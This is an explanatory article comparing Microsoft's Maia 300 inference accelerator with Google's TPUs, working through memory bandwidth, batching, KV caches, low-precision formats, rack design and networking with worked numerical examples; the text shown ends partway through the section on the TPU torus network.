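# Microsoft's Maia 300 compared with the custom AI chips of Google, Amazon and OpenAI

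## What a chip must do to run a language model

Maia 300 is the third generation of Maia, the line of AI chips that Microsoft designs for its own data centres. It is built for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Microsoft announced it on 12 October 2026 at the OCP Global Summit in San Jose, a conference of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The analyst Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, called the announcement "a plan with specifications attached". Microsoft said it would install Maia chips by the gigawatt from 2027 (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor). The Maia family would then become the "primary AI inference system for Microsoft products and services", according to Yahoo Finance, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026).

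Press coverage compared the chip with those of other companies from the first day. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, counted it among a "flurry of custom chips" from Microsoft's cloud rivals and from AI firms such as OpenAI. A custom chip is designed by or for the company that will run it, and Reuters said these companies all aim to reduce the dominance of Nvidia, the main general supplier. Google's chip is the TPU, Amazon's is Trainium, and OpenAI's is Jalapeño. An AFP report, The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), explained the timing by noting that Nvidia has had a near-monopoly on chips for training models, while the market for chips that run them is growing fast and still open to rivals. Sina Finance's *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google began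 designing chips before Microsoft, that observers consider them ahead, and that Nvidia hardware still does most of Microsoft's inference.

When Microsoft launched the previous chip, Maia 200, in January, it claimed three times the computing performance of Amazon's best Trainium on certain benchmarks and a lead over Google's newest TPU on others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026). Its headline efficiency claim for Maia 300 is against "leading GPU-based systems" that it did not name, so the claim doesn't show how the chip compares with the other three custom chips. Comparing the four therefore starts with the job they all do.

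### Training, prefill and decode

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by one matrix after another, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, and an accelerator is a processor built to do it quickly.

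Training sets the weights. *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake's survey of the field, describes a cycle in which a batch of text goes forward through every layer, and the system then works backwards from the error in the output to adjust the weights. Training a frontier model takes about 10<sup>25</sup> multiply-and-add operations. Inference leaves the weights unchanged and has no backward pass, but it runs every time somebody uses the product.

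Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in one pass. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in 2,000 multiplications, so the speed of the arithmetic usually limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch the next.

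During decode, the model also relates the newest token to all the earlier ones, in a step called attention. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, which the system stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with each token, and the chip reads it again for each new one. Long documents make the cache large, and so can agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps and may keep a long record of what they have done.

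### Memory bandwidth and the speed of decode

An accelerator keeps its data in two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SRAM is on the processor itself and is much faster, but holds much less. The specification page *maia 200* lists 216 GB of HBM and 272 MB of SRAM for Maia 200, a ratio of about 800 to one. The weights of a large model do not fit in the SRAM, so they stay in HBM and stream to the processor at every decode step.

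The same chip's specifications show how large this imbalance is. Microsoft (2026) rates Maia 200 at more than 5 petaFLOPS, or 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. Its HBM delivers 7 terabytes a second (TB/s), so the chip can do about 700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decode for a single user needs only two operations on each 8-bit weight, which is one byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

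This gives a simple limit on decode. A step cannot take less time than the chip needs to read the data:

$$t_{\text{step}} \ge \frac{W + nK}{B}$$

Here *W* is the size of the weights, *n* the number of users the chip serves at once, *K* the size of each user's KV cache, and *B* the memory bandwidth. Each step produces one token per user, so the total output is at most *n* divided by the step time.

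A chip running a hypothetical model with 50 GB of weights for 64 users, each with 1 GB of KV cache, must read 114 GB from memory at every step to generate one token per user. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a minimum time per step, regardless of the chip's arithmetic speed. At 18 TB/s, the bandwidth Peddie gives for Maia 300, a step takes at least 6.3 milliseconds, and the 64 users together receive at most about 10,100 tokens a second. At Maia 200's 7 TB/s, the minimum rises to 16.3 milliseconds and the maximum total drops to about 3,900 tokens a second.

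| Bandwidth | Users | KV cache per user | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens/s, all users | Tokens/s, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 TB/s | 64 | 1 GB | 114 GB | 16.3 ms | 3,900 | 61 |
| 18 TB/s | 64 | 1 GB | 114 GB | 6.3 ms | 10,100 | 158 |
| 18 TB/s | 1 | 1 GB | 51 GB | 2.8 ms | 353 | 353 |
| 18 TB/s | 128 | 1 GB | 178 GB | 9.9 ms | 12,900 | 101 |
| 18 TB/s | 1 | 3 GB | 53 GB | 2.9 ms | 340 | 340 |
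| 18 TB/s | 64 | 3 GB | 242 GB | 13.4 ms | 4,800 | 74 |

The token counts in the table are best cases in some respects, because no memory system sustains its rated bandwidth all the time and the estimate leaves out the time needed for arithmetic, prefill, and traffic between chips when a model spans several of them. Other omissions can make the counts too low. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only part of the weights, so a step for a small group of users may not need to read all 50 GB. Peake also describes speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the model checks them in a single pass, so one step can yield more than one token. The formula gives only a minimum time per step, and the table assumes that each step produces one token per user.

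### Batching and long contexts

Batching means serving many users in the same step, and most of the economics of inference depends on it. The chip reads the weights once per step, no matter how many users share them. In the example, going from one user to 64 raises total output from 353 to 10,100 tokens a second, about 29 times as many. The machine costs nearly the same to own and run either way, so the cost per token falls by almost the same factor.

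Batching makes each user wait longer. Each of the 64 users gets 158 tokens a second, instead of the 353 a lone user would get, because every step also reads the other 63 users' caches. A 500-token answer takes 3.2 seconds instead of 1.4. A company that runs a chat service may accept smaller batches to keep replies quick, while one that summarises documents overnight has no reason to. A figure for tokens per second therefore means little without the batch size and the speed per user.

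The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it must read a separate KV cache for each conversation. As the batch grows, the caches make up more of the data read, and each added user increases throughput by less. Doubling the example from 64 users to 128 raises total throughput by only 28%, and with 1 GB of cache per user, no batch could exceed 18,000 tokens a second on this chip.

Long contexts lower that ceiling. At 3 GB per user it is 6,000 tokens a second, and going from one user to 64 multiplies the output by 14 instead of 29. Peake describes this as a shift from a limit set by reading weights to one set by reading KV caches. Memory capacity also becomes a problem. The 242 GB in the last row of the table would fit in the 288 GB of a Maia 300 but not in the 216 GB of a Maia 200, whose operator would have to cut the batch or spread the work over more chips. Batching helps least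 with long documents and agents, which are among the workloads Microsoft is targeting.

### Smaller numbers and more chips

One way to read fewer bytes is to store each number in fewer bits. The low-precision formats FP8 and FP4 use 8 and 4 bits per number, and MXFP4 is a 4-bit format in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. Borkar and Dighe (2026) write in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, Microsoft's technical account of the chip, that "narrower representations reduce memory footprint and data movement". If the invented model's weights are in FP8, moving them to a 4-bit format cuts them from 50 GB to 25 GB. With 64 users, the total then rises from 10,100 tokens a second to 12,900. The caches stay the same size, so the total does not double. Halving them too would bring it to about 20,200.

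Arithmetic also speeds up, which helps prefill. Microsoft rates Maia 200 at over 10 petaFLOPS in FP4, twice its FP8 figure. But four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and rounding billions of weights that coarsely can make a model's answers worse. How much worse depends on the model and on how carefully its developers convert it, so FP4 and FP8 speeds are not directly comparable.

The other way is to divide the reading among several chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the invented model and its caches, each reads about 14 GB per step, and the step could take as little as 0.8 milliseconds. The eight chips also share one copy of the weights instead of each storing its own, which frees 350 GB for more users or longer conversations.

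But the chips must now combine their partial results inside every layer. If the model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, it needs 120 exchanges per token. To fit them all into 0.8 milliseconds, each would have to finish in less than 7 microseconds, even if nothing else took any time. The scale-up network carries these exchanges over very fast links that let a group of accelerators run one model as if they were a single machine. The scale-out network joins such groups across a data centre. It can be slower, since separate groups can serve separate users and exchange much less data.

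As Deutscher (2026) explains in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, chips exchange data differently within a rack and between racks, and data-centre designers have usually built a separate network for each. Maia 300 uses one Ethernet network for both, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

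The network also matters when prefill and decode run on separate groups of accelerators. Operators can split the work this way because prefill mainly strains arithmetic and decode mainly strains memory, and they can size each group to the demand. In Peddie's examples, a service for long documents needs more hardware for prefill, and a chat service needs more for decode. The first group must send the KV cache across the network before the second can take over the answer, which in the worked example means sending 1 GB for each user.

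### GPUs and custom chips

Everything so far applies to any accelerator, including Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable processor that runs thousands of small tasks in parallel. Peake stresses that the same Nvidia chip trains models, serves them, renders graphics and runs scientific simulations, all programmed through one software platform, CUDA. A company that designs a chip for its own data centres knows roughly which models the chip will run and can leave out what they do not need. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) presented the Maia 200 as Microsoft's first chip "optimized specifically for AI inference". A company that specialises its chip this way has to write much of the software itself, and risks models changing in ways the chip does not suit.

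Construction is a less reliable way to distinguish custom chips from Nvidia's. Maia 300 joins several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package. Reuters contrasted this with Nvidia's use of "one massive computing chip", but Peake lists Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell generation as a two-die chiplet design. Custom chips don't have a special kind of memory either. Deutscher notes that Maia 300 has the same amount of HBM as Rubin, Nvidia's flagship, with about 20% less bandwidth. By the decode formula alone, a single Rubin would outperform a single Maia 300. If Maia 300 produces tokens more cheaply or efficiently, the advantage must come from the power it draws, what Microsoft pays for it, or how well the network and software keep the memory busy.

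## Microsoft's Maia 300: chip, rack and network

### Four compute chiplets and eight memory stacks

Maia 200 is a single piece of silicon, or die, measuring 26 by 33 mm. That is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to *maia 200*, a paper the chip's design team published in August 2026. To build a bigger chip, Microsoft had to join several dies in one package. Maia 300 has four compute chiplets, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on N2P, a version of its 2-nanometre process. Deutscher lists three more chiplets around them. Two move data in and out of the accelerator, and a device control chiplet manages power and collects operating data. According to Peddie, the memory controllers are also outside the compute dies, so Microsoft can reserve its newest manufacturing process for arithmetic and choose the others based partly on cost.

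Eight stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, flank the compute chiplets. The stacks hold 288 GB in total and deliver 18 TB/s. Maia 200 has six stacks of the older HBM3e, with 216 GB and 7 TB/s. Each stack holds 36 GB in both designs, so the extra capacity comes entirely from the two added stacks. Most of the extra bandwidth comes from the newer memory, which delivers 2.25 TB/s per stack, up from about 1.2 TB/s.

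The package also draws more power, at 1 kW compared with 750 W for Maia 200, according to Schilling (2026) in *Microsoft Maia 300*. Dividing bandwidth by power gives 18 GB/s per watt for the new chip and 9.3 for the old one, which agrees with the rough doubling that Peddie reports.

Maia 200's memory is uniform, so software can treat all of it as equally near. Because Maia 300's processor is split into chiplets, each compute chiplet reaches the memory stacks beside it faster than those at the far end of the package. Software therefore has to put data near the chiplet that will use it. If the chiplets share the stacks evenly, each has 72 GB close by, with 4.5 TB/s of bandwidth.

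Decode suits this arrangement fairly well. Attention consists of many independent calculations, called heads, each with its own keys and values. Software could assign a head to one chiplet and store the head's keys and values, which are part of the KV cache, in the neighbouring stacks, so most reads stay local. Poor placement would send the same data across the package at every step.

### How software directs the data

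On a GPU, the threads that do the arithmetic usually also issue the instructions that fetch its data. Maia uses separate hardware for each job, a scheme Microsoft calls software-defined dataflow. Maia 300 keeps this scheme from Maia 200, which the design team's paper describes in detail.

A Maia 200 has four clusters, each with nine or ten tiles. Each tile contains a tensor unit for matrix multiplication, a more flexible vector processor, SRAM, engines that copy data, and a small control processor. The control processors run ordinary C or C++ programs that queue instructions for the other units, usually working some way ahead of them. These programs do none of the model's arithmetic.

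Semaphores, which are counters in hardware, keep the queues in step. An instruction can wait for up to two semaphores to reach a set value, and can change up to two when it finishes. Suppose the tensor unit needs a block of weights that is still in HBM:

1. A copy engine moves the block into the tile's SRAM and raises a semaphore.
2. The multiplication, already in the tensor unit's queue, starts when that semaphore reaches its threshold.
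3. The tensor unit raises a second semaphore when it finishes, and the vector processor starts on the result.
4. The copy engine has meanwhile begun to fetch the next block.

No control program has to intervene between these steps, so the memory and the arithmetic units can work at the same time.

Such planning is possible because a language model does almost the same thing for every token, so software can work out nearly all the memory addresses before the model runs. Mixtures of experts are the main exception, since the model selects the experts for a token only when that token arrives. In a Maia 200 tile, the vector processor reads the selection and passes it to the control processor next to it, which starts transfers that the software prepared earlier.

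Predictable data also lets Microsoft do without caches, in which hardware chooses what to keep in fast memory. Instead, Maia's software explicitly places data in SRAM. *maia 200* puts the overhead of a cache's extra circuitry at 30 to 35% in both area and energy. Programmers can write in PyTorch or Triton, two common tools for AI software, and leave the placement to a compiler. But to get close to the hardware's limits, they have to control data movement themselves in Microsoft's own low-level language, which Dighe and Levin call Nested Parallel Language.

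The team timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes that occur in inference. Multiplications limited by arithmetic reached up to 99.7% of the chip's peak in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 96% in FP8. Those limited by memory reached at most 51% of the rated bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8, which the team attributes to the small size of the matrices. The bandwidth figures are more relevant to decode, which is limited by memory. At 56% of rated bandwidth, the minimum step times in the previous section would be about 1.8 times as long.

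The paper's one test of a whole model is harder to interpret. It reports 2,434 tokens a second for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on "a Maia 200 chip" with 16,384 tokens of context. The weights take about 14 GB and the KV cache 0.9 GB. With 7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a chip could read that data only about 460 times a second, which limits one user on one chip to about 460 tokens a second. The reported figure is probably a total for several chips or several users.

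### Narrow formats and faster softmax

Maia stores numbers in one set of formats and computes with them in another. It can store weights in memory using very few bits, and a hardware unit converts them to a wider format before the arithmetic.

In MXFP4, each number has a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Thirty-two numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, which is a power of two. With a factor of 1/128, the format can represent 0.0156 and 0.0234 but nothing between them. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.0234, an error of 17%. The shared factor adds a quarter of a bit to each 4-bit number, for a total of 4.25 bits.

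Maia 300 has an improved version of MXFP4 and adds storage formats below 3 bits. At an assumed 2.5 bits per weight, the example model from the previous section would shrink from 50 GB in FP8 to about 16 GB. With 64 users and 1 GB of cache for each, the best-case output of one Maia 300 would rise from 10,100 tokens a second to about 14,500. The caches would then make up four-fifths of the data read, so compressing the weights further would help little.

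A format below 3 bits poses a greater risk to accuracy than FP4, which allows at least twice as many values. Dighe and Levin wrote in January that industry results show FP4 can keep "robust model accuracy", but they didn't cite any.

Microsoft also gave the vector processor instructions for softmax, a step in attention. For each new token, the model computes a score for every earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

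$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, each new token requires 100,000 exponentials per head in every layer.

Tensor units do not compute exponentials, so the much slower vector processor does this work. In each Maia 200 tile, the tensor unit can do about 85 times as many FP4 operations a second as the vector processor can in its own formats. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a chip design conference report, covers benchmarks in which attention on that chip peaked at 1.65 petaFLOPS. The same chip comes close to 5 petaFLOPS when it multiplies FP8 matrices. Softmax probably accounts for part of the gap, and it takes longer as conversations grow. Other new vector instructions convert numbers between low-precision formats.

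### Trays, racks and cooling

Each tray holds four accelerators, a host processor (the ordinary computer that manages them), and the host's memory and storage. A rack holds 24 of these trays, or 96 accelerators, and needs no separate host trays. Three more trays hold six switch chips that connect the accelerators.

The rack draws up to 167 kW, or about 1.7 kW per accelerator. If Schilling's 1 kW is the most a package can draw, the accelerators use up to 96 kW and the rest of the rack uses about 71 kW. Comparing chips by their own power ratings would therefore leave out about two-fifths of the rack's power.

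Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, and air cools the memory and storage in the trays. Operators can connect the rack to a building's water supply. Where a data centre has only air cooling, they can add a heat exchanger that passes the heat from the liquid to the air. Maia 200 has the same option, which the design team included because most data centres do not yet have liquid cooling.

A full Maia 300 rack has 27.6 TB of HBM. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 0.5 TB. It would fit in two accelerators, but a full rack can hold the model and about 27,000 KV caches of 1 GB each. The rack's total memory bandwidth is about 1,730 TB/s, roughly five times the 336 TB/s of a Maia 200 rack, which has 48 accelerators. That increase accounts for much of the sevenfold gain in tokens per rack that Microsoft claims.

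### One Ethernet network

Maia 300 uses a single Ethernet network for scale-up and scale-out traffic. Maia 200 already did, according to ServeTheHome. Each Maia 200 has 28 network links of 400 gigabits a second built into the chip, for a total of 1.4 TB/s in each direction. Twenty links (1 TB/s) run directly to the other three accelerators on the tray, and eight (0.4 TB/s) run to switches that connect the chip to the rest of the system.

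Maia 300 instead links accelerators directly in pairs and connects them to the rest of the rack electrically through switches. In January, Dighe and Levin had argued against networks that send all traffic through switches, because this adds delay and power use even between neighbouring chips. The new design incurs more of both, but it can closely connect 96 accelerators rather than four.

Tensor parallelism, which gives every accelerator a slice of each matrix, causes the heaviest traffic, and Microsoft keeps it within a rack. Microsoft lets two methods that put less load on the network span racks: expert parallelism, which places different experts on different accelerators, and pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different accelerators. A larger tightly connected group may therefore be worthwhile, because it lets Microsoft divide the weights among more accelerators and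 so shorten each decode step.

Adding accelerators shortens the reading time but not the network delays, so those delays limit how much speed can be gained. The *maia 200* paper estimates that a small message takes up to about 4 microseconds to cross that chip's switched network. The eight-chip example in the previous section needed 120 exchanges per token and had a minimum reading time of 0.8 milliseconds. At 4 microseconds each, the exchanges would add 0.48 milliseconds unless the chips could overlap them with other work.

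Optical switches join up to 128 racks into a superpod of 12,288 accelerators. Maia 200's largest group also spans 128 racks but has 6,144 accelerators, because each rack holds half as many. On Maia 200, links between racks are scarcer than links within them, because each first-level switch has 96 connections to accelerators and 32 to the next level. Maia 300's network can shift bandwidth between traffic within racks and traffic between them to suit the workload, according to Deutscher.

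The Maia 200 network runs Microsoft's own transport protocol over standard Ethernet. The protocol spreads each message's packets over many paths and resends only the lost ones. Microsoft can buy the switches from several suppliers because they are ordinary Ethernet models. The design team says the network makes up less than 20% of the system's cost.

The racks of one Maia 300 superpod draw about 21 MW at full power. A gigawatt would supply about 47 superpods, or 575,000 accelerators, if none of it went to cooling and other building equipment. Peddie points out that Microsoft has not disclosed what share of its AI work will run on Maia.

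### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user submits a report of 16,384 tokens and asks a question about it. A scheduler sends the prompt to a prefill worker, a group of accelerators that handles only prompts. The group fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer.

The size of that cache depends on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, each with four sets of keys and values. Every key and every value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

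$$2 \times 28 \times 4 \times 128 \times 2 = 57{,}344 \text{ bytes per token}$$

For 16,384 tokens, this comes to 0.94 GB. The prefill worker sends the cache over the scale-up network to a decode worker, a second group of accelerators. At the 0.4 TB/s one Maia 200 has for switched traffic, the transfer would take 2.3 milliseconds, or about 7 milliseconds if every accelerator in the rack were sending data to other racks at once. The design team gives typical service targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each later token, so the user would hardly notice the transfer.

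The decode worker adds the user to its batch and generates the rest of the answer. Because the phases are separate, a long prompt does not delay other users' answers. The separation also saves power, because Maia 200 has separate clocks for arithmetic and memory. Microsoft can run both clocks fast on prefill machines and slow the arithmetic clock on decode machines, where the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle. On Maia 300, Microsoft's schedulers can also add spare accelerators from another rack of the superpod without changing the low-level programs.

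### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft revealed its first Maia chip in 2023 and published the specifications the following year (Neowin, *Microsoft announces Maia 200, its 2nd-gen AI accelerator for cost-efficient inference*). In *Inside Maia 100*, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) described a chip for "large-scale AI workloads" in general, with 64 GB of HBM. It was designed for up to 700 W, but Microsoft provisioned only 500 W, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft deliberately chose to use old tech for its Nvidia GPU rival*. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* puts the largest group of chips that could work together at 2,304.

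| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2023 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| TSMC process | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm (compute chiplets) |
| Main processor | One die | One die | Four compute chiplets |
| HBM capacity | 64 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Time to read all HBM once | 36 ms | 31 ms | 16 ms |
| Peak arithmetic | 3 petaOPS (6-bit) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (FP4) | Up to 36% more than Maia 200 |
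| Power per accelerator | 500 W provisioned | 750 W | 1 kW |
| Largest group | 2,304 | 6,144 | 12,288 |

The time needed to read all the HBM helps explain why Microsoft raised bandwidth so much more than capacity. If a service must deliver a token to each user every 20 milliseconds, a Maia 200 can read at most 140 GB in that time, about two-thirds of its memory. Filling the rest with more users' caches would make tokens arrive too slowly for every user. A Maia 300 can read its whole memory in 16 milliseconds, so an operator could fill it with weights and caches and still meet the target, provided the chip sustained most of its rated bandwidth.

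On-chip memory fell from about 500 MB in Maia 100 to 272 MB in Maia 200. The reduction has little effect on decode performance, because either amount could hold 1% or less of a 50 GB model.

Compute has grown more slowly than bandwidth. Peddie writes that compute "rises by up to 36%", in a passage about whole racks, but it is unclear whether this applies to a rack or to a single accelerator. If it applies to a rack, each Maia 300 has about a third less compute than a Maia 200, which would be odd for a chip with newer silicon and a higher power limit. If it applies to each accelerator, the FP4 peak is about 13.8 petaFLOPS.

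On that second reading, a Maia 300 would process long prompts at most about a third faster than a Maia 200, but could run decode about 2.6 times as fast. A service that needed equal numbers of Maia 200s for prefill and decode would then need nearly two Maia 300s on prefill for each one on decode.

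## Google's TPU: matrix units and pods

Google began using its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015, eight years before Microsoft revealed a Maia chip. Both lines pair a matrix multiplication unit with a more flexible vector processor, and in both, software controls what goes into on-chip memory. Their networks differ more. Most TPUs pass data directly between neighbouring chips, in groups of up to 9,600.

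### How a systolic array multiplies

The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply, add and pass the result to the next cell. Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures*, compared the idea to a car assembly line because data passes through many processing elements before returning to memory.

A grid of four cells is enough to show the method. Each cell holds one weight, which stays in place for the whole calculation. The inputs are two rows of numbers, one for each of two tokens:

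$$\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23&34\\31&46\end{pmatrix}$$

Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Sums start at the top and move down. The bottom row of cells gets its inputs one cycle late, so each input meets the sum it belongs to.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
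|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

In cycle 2, the bottom-left cell receives the sum 5 from above and the input 6 from the left. It adds 6 × 3 and outputs 23, the first finished result. The array reads each input from memory once but uses it twice, and it never writes an unfinished sum to memory.

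A larger grid saves more memory reads. The first TPU has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells. In each cycle it reads 256 inputs, does 65,536 multiplications and writes 256 sums. A processor that fetched an input for every multiplication would make 256 times as many reads. Fewer reads save power, because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than the arithmetic itself, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The cells also need little control circuitry, which takes up only 2% of the chip.

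### When the array sits idle

Half the slots in the table are empty, because the last cell has no data at the start and the first cell has none at the end. A long stream of inputs makes this loss small, but a slow supply of weights is a bigger problem.

The first TPU reads its weights at 34 GB/s, so a full block of 65,536 one-byte weights takes about 1.9 microseconds to arrive, or 1,350 clock cycles. The array takes in one row of inputs per cycle, so it needs about 1,350 rows per block of weights to stay busy. One of Google's most heavily used applications at the time had a batch size of 200, which should keep the array busy about 15% of the time; Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.7%.

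According to estimates in the 2017 paper, the first TPU would have been 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast with the memory of a GPU of the time. Quadrupling its clock speed would have barely sped up the four of six test applications that were limited by memory. Decode on a modern chip has the same imbalance between compute and memory.

Matrices whose dimensions are not multiples of the array's also waste cells. A 600-by-600 matrix fills only 61% of the nine 256-by-256 blocks it needs. On a 512-by-512 array, the same matrix needs four larger blocks and fills only 34% of them, so the paper estimates that the larger array would take 32 microseconds instead of 18. This matters less for language models, whose matrices have thousands of rows and columns, and Google has since built larger arrays.

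The first TPU could not skip zeros in a matrix because Google left that feature out to finish the chip sooner. Softmax and other steps that aren't matrix multiplication need separate circuits on every TPU.

### From a single card to a pod

In 2013 Google projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. The chip sat on a card in an ordinary server, worked mainly with 8-bit integers and did only inference. Google bought GPUs for training.

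TPU v2 added support for training in 2017. It replaced the slow memory with HBM and linked to other TPUs so that 256 could work on one model as a group, which Google calls a pod. It also introduced BF16, a 16-bit format that gives up precision for range, which training needs because some of its numbers are extremely small.

| Chip | Year | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest pod |
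|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | 92 (8-bit integers) | 8 GB | 0.03 TB/s | None |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 (BF16) | 16 GB | 0.7 TB/s | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 (BF16) | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 (BF16) | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 (BF16) | 96 GB | 2.8 TB/s | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 (BF16), 4,614 (FP8) | 192 GB | 7.3 TB/s | 9,216 |

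The table leaves out some chips. The fifth generation also had a cheaper version, v5e, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the sixth, Trillium, was mainly for inference. Ironwood, the seventh, was the first TPU with circuits for FP8.

The TPU's record is some evidence that a company can manage the risk of models outgrowing a specialised chip. In 2016 simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's TPU work. By 2026 Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, made up 74%. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that TPU v2's block diagram still describes Ironwood, even though Google designed TPU v2 before the Transformer existed. They credit early decisions such as using systolic arrays, HBM and software-controlled memory, which later training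 chips from other companies also adopted. It also helped that all these models consist largely of matrix multiplication.

### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Each can do the other's job, but Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that the needs of training and inference have diverged.

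| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Both | Training | Inference |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.3 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.6 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 12.6 petaFLOPS (FP4) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (FP4) |
| Network in the pod | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

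Google's training chip, the 8t, is smaller than its inference chip, the 8i, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The 8t has six stacks of HBM and the 8i has eight, because inference needs more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. The 8t can do about 1,930 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the 8i about 1,170. The 8t even has less bandwidth than Ironwood.

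The 8i is not much faster than Ironwood on paper. If its FP4 rate is twice its FP8 rate, as Google says is true of the 8t, it does about 5 petaFLOPS in FP8, or 9% more than Ironwood, and it has 18% more memory bandwidth. Google nevertheless claims up to 80% more inference per dollar. Most of that gain would have to come from the narrower format, the extra SRAM, the new network or a lower price.

Google says the SRAM lets the 8i keep more of the KV cache on the chip. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model in the earlier Maia example, 384 MB holds the cache for about 6,700 tokens, even with nothing else stored there. The cache for a 16,000-token report would not fit. But a thousand chips have 384 GB of SRAM, so the feature makes more sense when Google spreads a model and its caches over much of a pod.

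Maia 300 has the same 288 GB of HBM as the 8i but reads it about twice as fast. With 64 users, the invented model from the first section would need at least 13.3 milliseconds per step on an 8i and at least 6.3 on a Maia 300. The difference is mainly because Maia 300 uses the newer HBM4. The 8i uses HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

In November Google added two more systems. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for models with very long contexts. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* that this gives it about 17.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 768 MB of SRAM. That bandwidth nearly matches one Maia 300's, but the package uses twice as many memory stacks if each 8i keeps its eight. TPU 8tx uses the 8t's silicon for inference on confidential data. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google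 advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that it keeps the data and the model's weights in a protected enclave while the chip processes them.

In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four systems as "coming soon". Ironwood was the newest TPU customers could rent.

### The torus and its optical switches

Each chip in an Ironwood pod links to six neighbours, two along each dimension of a three-dimensional grid. The links wrap around to connect chips at opposite edges, forming a 3D torus. Every TPU contains a router and forwards data for the others, so the pod needs no separate switch chips for this traffic, whereas a Maia 300 rack needs six.

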